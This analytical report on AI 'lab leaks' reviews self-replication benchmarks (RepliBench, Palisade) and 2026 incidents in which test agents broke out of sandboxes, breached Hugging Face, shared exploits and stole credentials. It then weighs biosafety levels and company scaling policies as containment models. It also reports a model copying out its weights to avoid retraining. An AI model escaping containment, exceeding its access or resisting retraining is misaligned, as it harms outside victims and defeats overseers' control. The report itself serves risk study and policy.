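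The best-known test is AISI's *RepliBench*, which divides replication into four abilities. A model must obtain its weights, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and then keep its hold on them while evading human control. *RepliBench* has 20 groups of tasks, which include opening a cloud-computing account through simulated email and text-message checks, and moving weights off servers with varying levels of security. The best of the first seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions, that fell to nine. All of the models failed the identity check, which required a fake ID and a matching photograph. This would have made it hard for them to use banks without a human helper.

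Later models did much better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. AISI cautions that these models are unlikely to succeed under real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would have to complete several of them in sequence undetected. Models were best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and weakest at installing themselves and remaining installed.

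RepliBench provides stronger evidence that a model cannot replicate itself than that it can. A model that fails a necessary step probably cannot replicate, but AISI does not claim that a model that passes each step separately could complete them all in a row.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their agents had to break into a second computer, copy a model and its software onto it, and start a working copy there. The results for two companies' models changed a great deal in less than a year.

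| Model | Released | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

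The last column overstates GPT-5.4's success rate because it excludes refusals, which made up more than half of the model's runs. Counting every run, it succeeded in 15%. In a separate trial, a small open-weight Qwen model made by Alibaba copied itself to three further computers in turn, reaching its third continent after 2 hours and 41 minutes. It received one instruction at the start and no help after that.

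The Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model supplied by Air and colleagues rather than copying themselves, because they have no access to their own weights. The 81% is the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 could set up this different, openly available model on a weak target, and it does not measure whether Claude could get out of Anthropic. The researchers also told the agents to replicate and named the computer to attack. That computer had a single easily exploited flaw, no defenses, and the specialised chips needed to run the copy. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

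Outside experts have focused on model size. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos would currently need too many resources to replicate itself. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would also tend to attract attention. He expects criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks to cause trouble sooner. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called the Palisade system "more a worm with a planner attached."

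Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. They add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the typical organisation takes ten days to notice an intruder, a figure from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. This is a good answer for small models. The Qwen model's file is about 119 gigabytes, and smaller versions run on a single chip that anyone can rent for a dollar or two an hour. The answer is weaker for frontier models, whose copies may need much more hardware, of a specialised kind, and would need it continuously.

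In some of the successful runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the public Qwen weights from Hugging Face without being prompted to, instead of copying the file it already had. An agent that had leaked from a laboratory might similarly set up a weaker open-weight model to carry on its task. The frontier model's weights would never have moved, but the substitute would keep running after the developer had shut the original down.

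The ability to replicate creates a risk of accidental loss of control only if models also tend to use it. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI had found no evidence by late 2025 of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In the recorded cases, experimental conditions encouraged the behaviour. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it reviewed point in opposite directions. Its mid-2025 cut-off excludes the Palisade results, but those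 provide no evidence about tendency.

The claim that an escaped frontier model could sustain itself is the weakest of the first four premises for now, but that is changing quickly. Meanwhile, the companies have been giving it less formal attention. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Perhaps both companies expect their other tests to catch the same danger, but the timing looks poor given that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

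### An escaped system can do severe harm

An AI agent has no body, so the obvious way for it to cause harm is through computer attacks. According to AISI, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023. By the end of 2025 the best completed 50%, and that year a model completed, for the first time, a task that normally requires a person to have more than ten years' experience. Models still struggled with long attacks. On a simulated network with nine targets to reach in order, they were getting better at the easiest of the first three but rarely reached the other two.

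That last finding is out of date. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents carried out a whole attack against a real company, which shows that AI agents can string the steps together. Hundreds of them were sharing what they found, so the breach isn't directly comparable to one model working on a test network.

The agents used that access to take credentials and private data, which is serious for Hugging Face and the people whose data it was. Scientific American describes the disclosed damage as limited, though one expert it interviewed expects people to look back on the breach as a turning point. AISI has found no real-world harm from its own incident. Neither account reports injuries or the failure of a service that people's lives depend on. AI lab leaks have harmed a few companies, but the idea that they could cause a catastrophe is still an extrapolation.

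A sceptic could add that governments have employed skilled hackers for decades, with large budgets and hostile intentions, without bringing down civilisation. Defenders repair flaws, cancel stolen passwords and restore data from backups. It isn't obvious why an agent optimising for a good test score would do more damage than a military unit trying to cause harm.

Agents are fast and numerous, and they can hit targets nobody would rationally choose. Damage to some targets also spreads. Malicious code in a popular open-source project reaches everyone who installs the next version, so the attempt in the AISI tests was more worrying than its outcome. It failed because a human reviewer was careful, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

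Bengio and colleagues list three features of an agent's surroundings that affect how much harm could result, namely how critical the systems around it are, what access it has, and what it has permission to do. In an ordinary deployment, the people who set up the agent decide all three. A leaked agent that steals passwords can increase its own access and permissions, as OpenAI's agents did, and may then reach systems that no one would have trusted it with. If those systems ran a hospital or a power grid, the harm could be severe, but it would still fall well short of human extinction, for which the recorded incidents give no direct evidence.

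Biology is the most commonly mentioned route to mass death, and models know a great deal about it. AISI reports that the best models score almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about what has gone wrong in a chemistry or biology experiment. But somebody still has to do the laboratory work, so for now this ability matters more for misuse by people than for an agent that escapes by accident.

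### People will not stop it in time

This premise depends on how well shutdown works. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial," since "you literally unplug a cable," but that doing the same worldwide would be "almost impossible." His answer makes the premise depend closely on whether a system can copy itself out of the laboratory. Until it does, the hard part is noticing that something has gone wrong.

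In the July tests at AISI, staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the alert came on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. It came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes the same weakness a year earlier, in two 2025 exercises where participants played out a loss of control at a frontier company. The institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

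Vermeer also doubts that companies would want to use a kill switch even if they had one, because stopping a system is expensive and competitors would carry on. None of the 2026 incidents involved the harder cases, in which a copy is running on someone else's hardware or a model tries to prevent its own shutdown.

### Sceptics, and people who give numbers

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about loss of control. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior first.

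Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped to develop the neural networks behind today's AI, has long argued that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the most extreme scenarios are a long way off. His argument is much less relevant to the risk of leaks, because OpenAI's agents did not need human-level intelligence to break into Hugging Face.

The most developed sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which are "normal" in their sense even though they transformed the world. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so does not require drastic new policies. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. According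 to a critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence incoherent in its usual form and expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position allows for accidents, provided people can manage them by familiar means. The record of July is mixed evidence for this. Hugging Face's staff used their existing monitoring to shut the agents out within about two days of the break-in, which is roughly what one would expect from the essay. But at OpenAI, the people responsible for controlling the agents had the right evidence in June and let them carry on. If controlling AI became a large part of everyone's work, many people would be making that kind of decision.

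Gary Marcus, a researcher who discussed the breakouts in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, has spent years disputing grand claims about language models and has also long called for regulation of AI. These positions are compatible because a system doesn't have to be brilliant to be dangerous, and one that misinterprets its restrictions may be more likely to violate them.

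President Trump made a much broader dismissal on 14 September 2026, when he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Business Standard reports that he also argued that tighter controls could weaken the United States against China.

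His question about motives is fair, and Klonick offers a possible answer. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's most grandiose claims and so also serves as advertising. In her reading, OpenAI's apology worked as a boast about how capable its models were. Readers should therefore discount the companies' warnings somewhat, but not entirely, because some of the evidence comes from parties without this motive. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, detected it, and AISI is a government body that had to admit its own failings. Rivalry with China may be a reason to accept more risk, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

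Several prominent people have estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Business Standard reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considers a 10% chance of AI killing all humans "not unreasonable." Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who has worked at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10% over the next decade. Bilal Chughtai, who recently resigned from Google DeepMind, gave no number but said that AI had the potential to "kill us all."

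These estimates are for extinction caused by AI in general. That includes deliberate misuse, a gradual handover of decisions, and people releasing highly independent systems on purpose, a possibility that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* raises. None of the estimates isolates the share that would begin with a laboratory accident. They also leave out a serious loss of control that kills few people or none. They show that some well-informed people are frightened, but are otherwise of limited use as evidence about lab leaks.

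Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, questions whether precise probabilities are useful here, though Business Standard quotes him as saying, "We are rolling dice with immense risks." He is probably right to doubt precise figures. AISI's 8.2% figure was based on 122 actual runs and still didn't carry over to the next setting, while estimates of the probability of extinction aren't based on any runs.

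As a rough ranking, more leaks are close to certain if companies keep testing at this scale, and a leak that does expensive damage to outsiders is likely. An irreversible leak looks unlikely with the systems tested so far, mainly because no one has shown a frontier model getting its own weights out of a defended laboratory and keeping itself running elsewhere.

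## How biosafety levels work, and what carries over to AI

Biologists have long studied things that could kill people outside the laboratory, and they contain each piece of work according to how dangerous it is. The standard guide in the United States is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The manual, first published in 1984, sets out four biosafety levels, which Anthropic took as the model for its AI safety levels.

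### The four levels

A biosafety level is a package of working practices, safety equipment and building features. Each level keeps the requirements of the level below and adds more.

| Level | Kind of germ | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well understood and not known to make healthy adults ill, such as *Bacillus subtilis* | Training, supervision, hand washing | Coats and gloves; work on an open bench | A door and a sink |
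| BSL-2 | Causes disease of varying severity, mostly through swallowing, cuts or splashes, such as *Salmonella* | Warning signs, restricted entry, care with needles | A biosafety cabinet for work that throws up droplets | A steam steriliser within reach |
| BSL-3 | Can infect through the air and may kill, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Controlled entry; staff decontaminate all waste | A cabinet for all open work; respirators as needed | Two sets of self-closing doors; air flows inward and does not recirculate |
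| BSL-4 | Exotic, life-threatening and without a vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Staff change clothes on the way in, shower on the way out, and decontaminate everything that leaves | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | A separate building or isolated zone with its own air, exhaust and decontamination systems |

A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that filters the air around the work. At BSL-3 and above, fans keep the air pressure in the laboratory lower than in the corridor, so if a seal fails, air leaks in rather than out.

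Most biology doesn't need heavy containment equipment. *Summary of Biosafety Level-1 & 2 for Infectious Agents* describes BSL-1 as appropriate for teaching undergraduates. There are only dozens of BSL-4 laboratories worldwide.

### Choosing a level

The 2007 edition of the CDC and NIH manual lists four primary criteria for biosafety levels. Infectivity is how easily a germ establishes an infection, for instance how small a dose is enough. Severity is how ill it makes people. Transmissibility is how readily it passes from one host to the next, above all through the air. The nature of the work covers what staff do with the germ, including how much they grow and whether a procedure sprays it into the air. The manual also lists origin, meaning whether the germ already circulates locally or comes from elsewhere.

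There is no formula for adding these up. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, stresses that a biosafety level comes from a risk assessment, not from the germ alone. The same organism can require different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. For example, a hospital laboratory can test blood for HIV at BSL-2, but a plant that grows the virus in bulk needs BSL-3.

The head of the laboratory is mainly responsible for choosing the level. For known germs, the manual gives specialists' recommendations, but the chapter containing them, *Agent Summary Statements*, describes them as only a starting point for the laboratory's own assessment. The rule is stricter for poorly understood germs. Under Florida State University's *BSL-4*, staff handle a close relative of a BSL-4 germ at BSL-4 and may move it to a lower level only once they have enough data.

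### Who checks, and what has legal force

The manual is not legally binding on its own. CDC describes it as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document." The biorisk official Jeff Potts calls its contents "performance-based guidelines" in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a set of slides about the manual. But CDC and NIH acknowledge in their 2009 revision that legislation has sometimes made the advice compulsory.

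Biosafety rules are enforced partly through funding. A university that takes NIH funding for genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee, which reviews projects before they start. At Tennessee State University, the committee approves work with infectious agents only if the work conforms to the manual. The committee must also report significant accidents and violations of NIH's genetic engineering rules to NIH within 30 days. Under Texas A&M University-Commerce's *Biosafety Laboratory Manual Requirements*, each laboratory must keep its committee's approval letter and three years of inspection reports on hand.

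The strictest rules cover "select agents", a list of germs and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola virus, that could severely threaten public health or farming. A laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture, before holding any of them. Registration entails authorisation, personnel requirements, written plans, documentation and annual inspections, according to UNC's *Biological Safety Manual*. CDC can also stop the work. In 2007 it halted all select-agent research at Texas A&M University after the university failed to report a worker's brucellosis infection, and in 2019 it did the same at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, partly because of faulty waste water treatment.

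A private company that takes no federal research money and works with unlisted germs has far fewer rules to follow. Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, thinks oversight should be judged by whether comparable risks are treated comparably wherever they occur. The American system does rather badly by that test, though it is changing. NIH has proposed a broader policy to replace its genetic engineering rules, and the federal government now refuses to fund defined kinds of dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters germs in ways that can make them more harmful.

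International oversight is even weaker. RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) points out that no international rule requires reporting on BSL-4 laboratories. Only three of the countries with such laboratories have a national policy for supervising legitimate research that someone could misuse. A voluntary international standard for managing these risks has existed since 2019, but none of the dozens of laboratories in a survey RAND cites had signed up to it.

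### How often germs get out

Researchers have been counting laboratory infections since the 1940s. Robert Pike and Edward Sulkin collected 4,079 cases from 1930 to 1978, of which 168 were fatal. Karen Byers and Lynn Harding found 1,267 cases and 22 deaths in the literature of the following two decades. In a 2023 review in *The Lancet Microbe*, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found 309 cases and eight deaths between 2000 and 2021, as well as 16 incidents in which a germ escaped from a laboratory.

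Reported infections fell from about 85 a year to 14. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the counts are not comparable. Pike and Sulkin sent questionnaires to thousands of laboratories, while the later reviews relied on published reports, and laboratories have little reason to publish their own mistakes. No one recorded how many people worked with germs in each period either, so we can't calculate infection rates. For more than 80% of the infections before 1978, nobody could identify an accident as the cause.

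Compulsory reporting gives a clearer picture, though only of the most tightly regulated laboratories. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories that held select agents sent the government 727 reports of possible losses or releases. Eleven people were infected, none died, and none infected anyone else. This fits GovAI's description of laboratory accidents as "frequent but usually lower-consequence."

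Two older cases had much worse outcomes. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox, which had already disappeared from the wild. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. Doctors took almost two weeks to diagnose her, and she died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease and survived. Official investigators led by the microbiologist Reginald Shooter thought the virus had probably travelled up a service duct, but a court later acquitted the university of safety offences, and the route remains unknown. The World Health Organization had refused to make the laboratory an official smallpox centre, partly because of safety concerns.

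In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed tainted meat, and no Russian president admitted that the military was responsible until 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1994 that at least 66 people had died and that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. According to Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist, one shift had removed a clogged filter and the next had started the machinery without replacing it.

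Neither case is a fair test of the modern levels, since both came before the American manual and Sverdlovsk was a secret weapons plant. A 2004 SARS outbreak in Beijing is a better test. Nine people caught the disease and one died after staff at a virology institute worked outside high containment with virus they wrongly believed they had killed. The current edition of the manual has an appendix on inactivating germs and checking that the inactivation worked.

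The counts may also leave out the most important events. The book chapter *Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes the 1977 influenza pandemic, which involved a strain from the 1950s. Most researchers attribute that pandemic to either a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. The chapter also cites a 2024 study in which most experts thought COVID-19 had a natural origin, but roughly 20% thought another origin was more likely than not. If either pandemic started with a laboratory escape, that escape did more harm than all the infections in the surveys combined.

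People who have studied laboratory accidents tend to be worried by them. The journalist Alison Young has investigated accidents at prestigious American laboratories for more than 15 years. After interviewing her, the host of the podcast 80,000 Hours called such accidents disturbingly frequent. In 2026, after a scare over a possible plague death in Russia, the medical journal *BMJ* published Chris Baraniuk's history of laboratory leaks. A summary of the article in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* describes leaks as "not uncommon."

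The amount of dangerous work has also increased. Lingenfelter (2026), in *When Defense Multiplies Risk*, recounts how American high-containment laboratories multiplied after the 2001 anthrax attacks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that agencies had expanded without a shared strategy. Each assessed its own needs, and no one compared the total number of laboratories with what the country required. An AI company with good rules for a single test could make the same mistake if it keeps adding tests.

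Biosafety levels therefore probably make accidents rarer and smaller, but nobody has good enough numbers to say by how much.

### The virologist's complaint

In October 2026 the virologist Angela Rasmussen used the comparison for satire, retelling the year's AI incidents with viruses in place of models. An imagined person on the street reacts as viruses from "Lab 1" reach a rival laboratory, then Europe, then the Australian government. This person wants an investigation, then tighter regulation, then outside oversight, and gets none of them.

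The comparison with virology works because it needs so few changes. A virology laboratory that had let a germ escape into another institution would not expect to decide by itself when to resume work. Rasmussen overstates her case when she writes that virologists don't take catastrophic risks and aren't allowed to. The government has just stopped funding some experiments because it considers them that dangerous, and the main biosafety manual is advisory. Her complaint still holds, because virologists answer to a committee, a funder and sometimes a federal inspector, while an AI company may be overseen only by its own staff.

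Her satire is about regulation. Whether the levels themselves would suit AI is a separate question, and it depends on some facts about germs that people in biosafety take for granted.

### What is different about a model

Biologists usually know roughly what a germ does before they start work on it, and they use that knowledge to set the biosafety level. Testers of a frontier model run the experiment to find out what it can do, so the analogy fails here as it stands. The best reply is that biosafety has a rule for unknown germs, which is to start at a high level and move down when the data allow. Earlier models also give AI developers some idea of what to expect from the next one.

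Biology is losing some of its advance knowledge too. In a study that Common Dreams' *Scientists Sound Alarm on AI-Generated Biological Viruses Amid Unregulated Industry* reports, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had an AI model design hundreds of new viruses, and learned only by making and testing them that 16 worked. (These viruses infect bacteria and pose no danger to people.)

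The reply seems right, but following it would be expensive, because a company would do much of its most valuable work under its slowest conditions if every new frontier model began at the top level. Containment would also have to begin during training, before any formal assessment, because OpenAI's first warnings in May came from training runs.

An AI model is also easier to move than a germ. Someone has to carry a vial, but a model is a file, and a perfect copy can be sent across the world without anyone touching it. Other differences make AI easier to contain. An escaped model needs large amounts of somebody else's computing hardware, while an escaped virus can multiply inside ordinary people. The model's file is also large, so limiting outgoing data can partly contain it.

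Marburg virus has to leave the lab to infect people outside it, but an AI agent can do harm outside without any copy of it leaving, as OpenAI's agents did in July. For AI, the counterpart of sealing the room is restricting the network connection, because a locked building does very little to contain an agent with a live connection.

The analogy is weakest where it assumes that the dangerous thing does not look for ways out of its container. A high-grade air filter stops at least 99.97% of the particles that are hardest to catch, and engineers can expect the same result tomorrow because germs do not search for flaws in the filter. A sandbox's measured failure rate goes out of date as soon as one agent finds a flaw and posts it where others can read it, as OpenAI's agents did. Even a very good record might therefore be little help in predicting how well a sandbox will contain the next model.

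One of two decent replies is that the manual already covers creatures that try to get out. It has a separate set of four levels for work with infected animals, which bite, scratch and escape from cages. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* describes the training the animal section requires and the duties it gives to the biosafety officer and the committee. This reply is only partly convincing, because an AI system, unlike an animal, might be able to read the documentation for its own containment.

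The stronger reply is that biological laboratories also have to protect against intelligent people, such as an employee who wants to steal a germ, and the manual has a chapter on guarding against them. Computer security likewise assumes an opponent who looks for weaknesses. AI laboratories could keep the graded structure of biosafety while taking most of their measures from security. The levels would then mainly help decide how much security a given test needs, and the details of cabinets and airlocks would not carry over.

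A BSL-4 laboratory can aim to contain Marburg virus permanently because it does not grow the virus to sell. AI companies build models for customers, and every extra week in containment costs money, so they have a reason to end containment early that most biologists do not have. Still, what a company sells is usually different from what it tests. In July OpenAI was mostly testing a research model that it did not plan to release, and it had removed the usual filters from the public model it was also testing. The assumption that containment can be permanent holds for those test versions, even though it fails for the product.

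The last assumption is that someone outside the laboratory can stop the work. This is true for select agents in the United States and less true for other germs. In July 2026, no American agency licensed tests of AI models or inspected the sandboxes. A legislature could change that, so the lack of outside control seems closer to a reason for copying biosafety than an objection to it.

Some biologists would resist even that. The American Society for Microbiology's *Nearer the Bench Than the Beltway* presents a commentary by David Franz and James Le Duc, two former heads of high-containment laboratories, who want the leaders of research organisations, rather than government officials, to be responsible for safety. People close to the work understand it best, and an outside inspector would probably not have noticed the June break-in at OpenAI any sooner. But OpenAI's staff noticed it, understood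 much of what they saw, and still let the run continue. The Army institute at Fort Detrick, which Franz once commanded, is also an awkward example for his argument, because CDC stopped its work in 2019, long after he had left.

Biologists also have a stronger personal reason than AI engineers to follow safety rules, because a careless biologist may be the first to catch the disease. An engineer who misconfigures a sandbox risks embarrassment, while the damage falls on someone else's company. Advice that biologists mostly follow voluntarily might therefore need legal force in AI to have the same effect.

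### The comparison with aircraft

Some people think test flights are a better model for AI testing than germ containment. Engineers can test an aircraft's parts on the ground, but eventually they have to fly the whole thing, and then it can hit something. The same goes for an agent, because tests of its separate abilities may not predict how it behaves on a realistic task.

This comparison fits release much better. An aircraft maker intends from the start to carry passengers, and must satisfy a regulator that the design is safe before doing so. The comparison also suggests testing where a failure would harm few people. American regulations confine test flights to open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic, because some prototypes will crash however careful the engineers are. OpenAI ran an attack test in which a single flawed service separated tens of thousands of agents from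 the public internet, which is hard to reconcile with that principle.

The aircraft comparison is worse at describing how the damage spreads. A crashed plane does not go on to bring down other aircraft, but stolen passwords, planted programs and copied weights can keep causing harm after the test is over. Laboratory biosafety was designed for hazards of that kind. A company could use both comparisons, the biological one to decide how to contain a model under test and the aviation one to decide when it may leave containment.

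### Grading a cyber test

The five criteria might be applied, for example, to a test of offensive hacking skill with the safeguards off, like the one OpenAI ran in July. They would have to be adapted to AI, and there is more than one way to do that.

| Criterion | What it could mean for an agent | Evidence from OpenAI's tests | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectivity | How easily it gets into systems it has no permission to enter | Agents took administrator control of the package service in June | High |
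| Severity | How much harm it does once inside | Stolen credentials, private data and code; no known injuries | Moderate |
| Transmissibility | How readily it moves to further systems, or passes its methods to other agents | One machine to several clusters in under 13 hours; a board with about 1,200 agents | High |
| Nature of the work | Whether the task provokes the danger, and on what scale | The task was to break in; filters off; some tasks impossible; tens of thousands of agents | High |
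| Origin | Whether people already have experience with the model | Mostly a new research model; a few agents on a public one | Mostly unfamiliar |

Some of this evidence came from the breach, but the conclusion doesn't depend on hindsight. By 7 July, when testing resumed, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over the package service and were using it to exchange notes. OpenAI also chose the scale of the test and chose to run it without the filters.

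Level 3 seems right for the public model. Severity alone could justify level 2, because nobody was hurt, but the other criteria also count. In biology, a germ that spreads easily gets stricter treatment than an equally harmful one that doesn't. The step from BSL-3 to BSL-4 depends largely on whether a treatment exists, and the closest equivalent here is the ability to stop the agents and repair the damage. OpenAI still had that ability, at least once it knew what was happening.

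The research model, by contrast, would start at level 4 under the rule for poorly understood relatives of dangerous germs, and would stay there until the data justified moving it down. It was new, its makers had trained it to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and an attack test had already got out of control in June.

The level 4 requirement most likely to have prevented the breach is a dedicated supply. A BSL-4 laboratory does not share its air and exhaust systems with the rest of the building. OpenAI's agents all drew software from one shared service that could reach the internet. Had staff copied the necessary packages onto an isolated network beforehand, with a separate copy for each sandbox, the same flaws would not have given the agents access to the internet, and the agents would also have lost their message board. This would have been inconvenient, because staff would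 have had to work out in advance which packages the tasks needed, but it would probably not have spoiled a test whose targets were all supposed to be inside the sandbox.

Decontamination might have helped too. BSL-4 staff treat everything that leaves the room as contaminated. For an AI test, this would mean wiping every machine and replacing every password between runs, so that agents can't use anything left over from an earlier run. This would probably have removed the leftover keys that agents used on 19 July, though not the behavior the model had learned in training.

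Other requirements, such as suits and showers, have no obvious use in AI labs because they protect the staff, who were never in danger. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Occupational Health Program* suggests giving workers who handle the most dangerous biological agents a card with emergency phone numbers, including those of doctors. AI testers could adapt this precaution by giving their agents' traffic an identifying label with a number to call. Hugging Face spent days dealing with an attack without knowing whose AI agents were responsible. A label could help a victim find the right people quickly, though a capable agent might remove it.

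Assigning a high containment level would not have helped Anthropic, whose supposedly closed network was open. The biosafety manual tells high-containment laboratories to verify that the building works as designed before they open, and to check again at least once a year. The equivalent for AI is a quick check before each test that the network is closed.

The four levels do not spell out which events should halt the work automatically, and the June alert shows why such a list is needed. GovAI proposes stop conditions of this kind for self-driving laboratories, where machines carry out biological experiments with little human help. A simple condition for OpenAI's test could have been to stop and review the run if agents communicated through a channel nobody gave them. That rule would have ended the June run without requiring the on-call staff to judge how serious the alert was.

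## Graded containment standards for AI

AI companies were writing graded safety standards well before the leaks of 2026. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar ones. All three companies took up the biosafety idea that precautions should grow with the danger. But their standards mainly addressed the risk that thieves would steal a model or customers would misuse one, and gave much less coverage to the risk that a model would get out during a test.

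### How a standard works

A graded standard combines a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, the safeguards the model then needs, and a rule for what the company does if those safeguards are missing. Suppose the threshold is the ability to guide a science graduate through making a dangerous pathogen. The company might test for it with written questions about laboratory work, and then with a trial in which volunteers use the model while working in a real laboratory. If the model helps the volunteers enough to meet the threshold, the company must filter requests for this kind of help and guard the weights more closely, and it must not release the model until it has done both.

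According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three early policies, all the companies set conditions for halting development and deployment. They also typically planned to test models during training and both before and after release.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds should come in pairs, one for the danger a model poses, such as its score on a weapons test, and one for how well the safeguards work, such as how often they stop a determined attacker. When a model reaches the first threshold, the company has to reach the second or pause. Without the second threshold, a company could meet its own standard with a filter that hardly works.

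### Anthropic's levels from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's policy began as a set of if-then promises. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company would add a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI safety level, or ASL. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, recounts that it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need. BSL-4 was easier to define because biologists wrote it for germs that had already killed people.

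Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, used labels such as "ASL-3" only for safeguards, whereas earlier versions had also used them for models. Anthropic could then match safeguards to one dangerous ability without reclassifying the whole model. The new version also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, changed autonomous replication from a trigger to a checkpoint, and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still well short of each threshold.

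On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These were small failings, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. But the company wrote the rules, found the violations and decided how much they mattered without an outside inspector.

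In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. That is probably true, but the promise would have forced the company to define the levels it had left blank.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3, which consists of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard addresses misuse, chiefly by people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic meets it with classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The security standard addresses theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's plans for it included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, making that access temporary, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

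In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get that access by tricking the filters than through a theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

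This argument is reasonable for weapons but applies less well to AI lab leaks, because an agent that works inside the company's network and finds a password resembles a skilled insider more than a burglar. A standard that does not have to stop skilled insiders may not stop such an agent either.

Anthropic did not fully apply even the level it had activated. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Presumably few if any of the contractors wanted a weapon, but annual inspections of select-agent laboratories exist to find this kind of gap between declared and applied safeguards.

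### What version 3.0 kept

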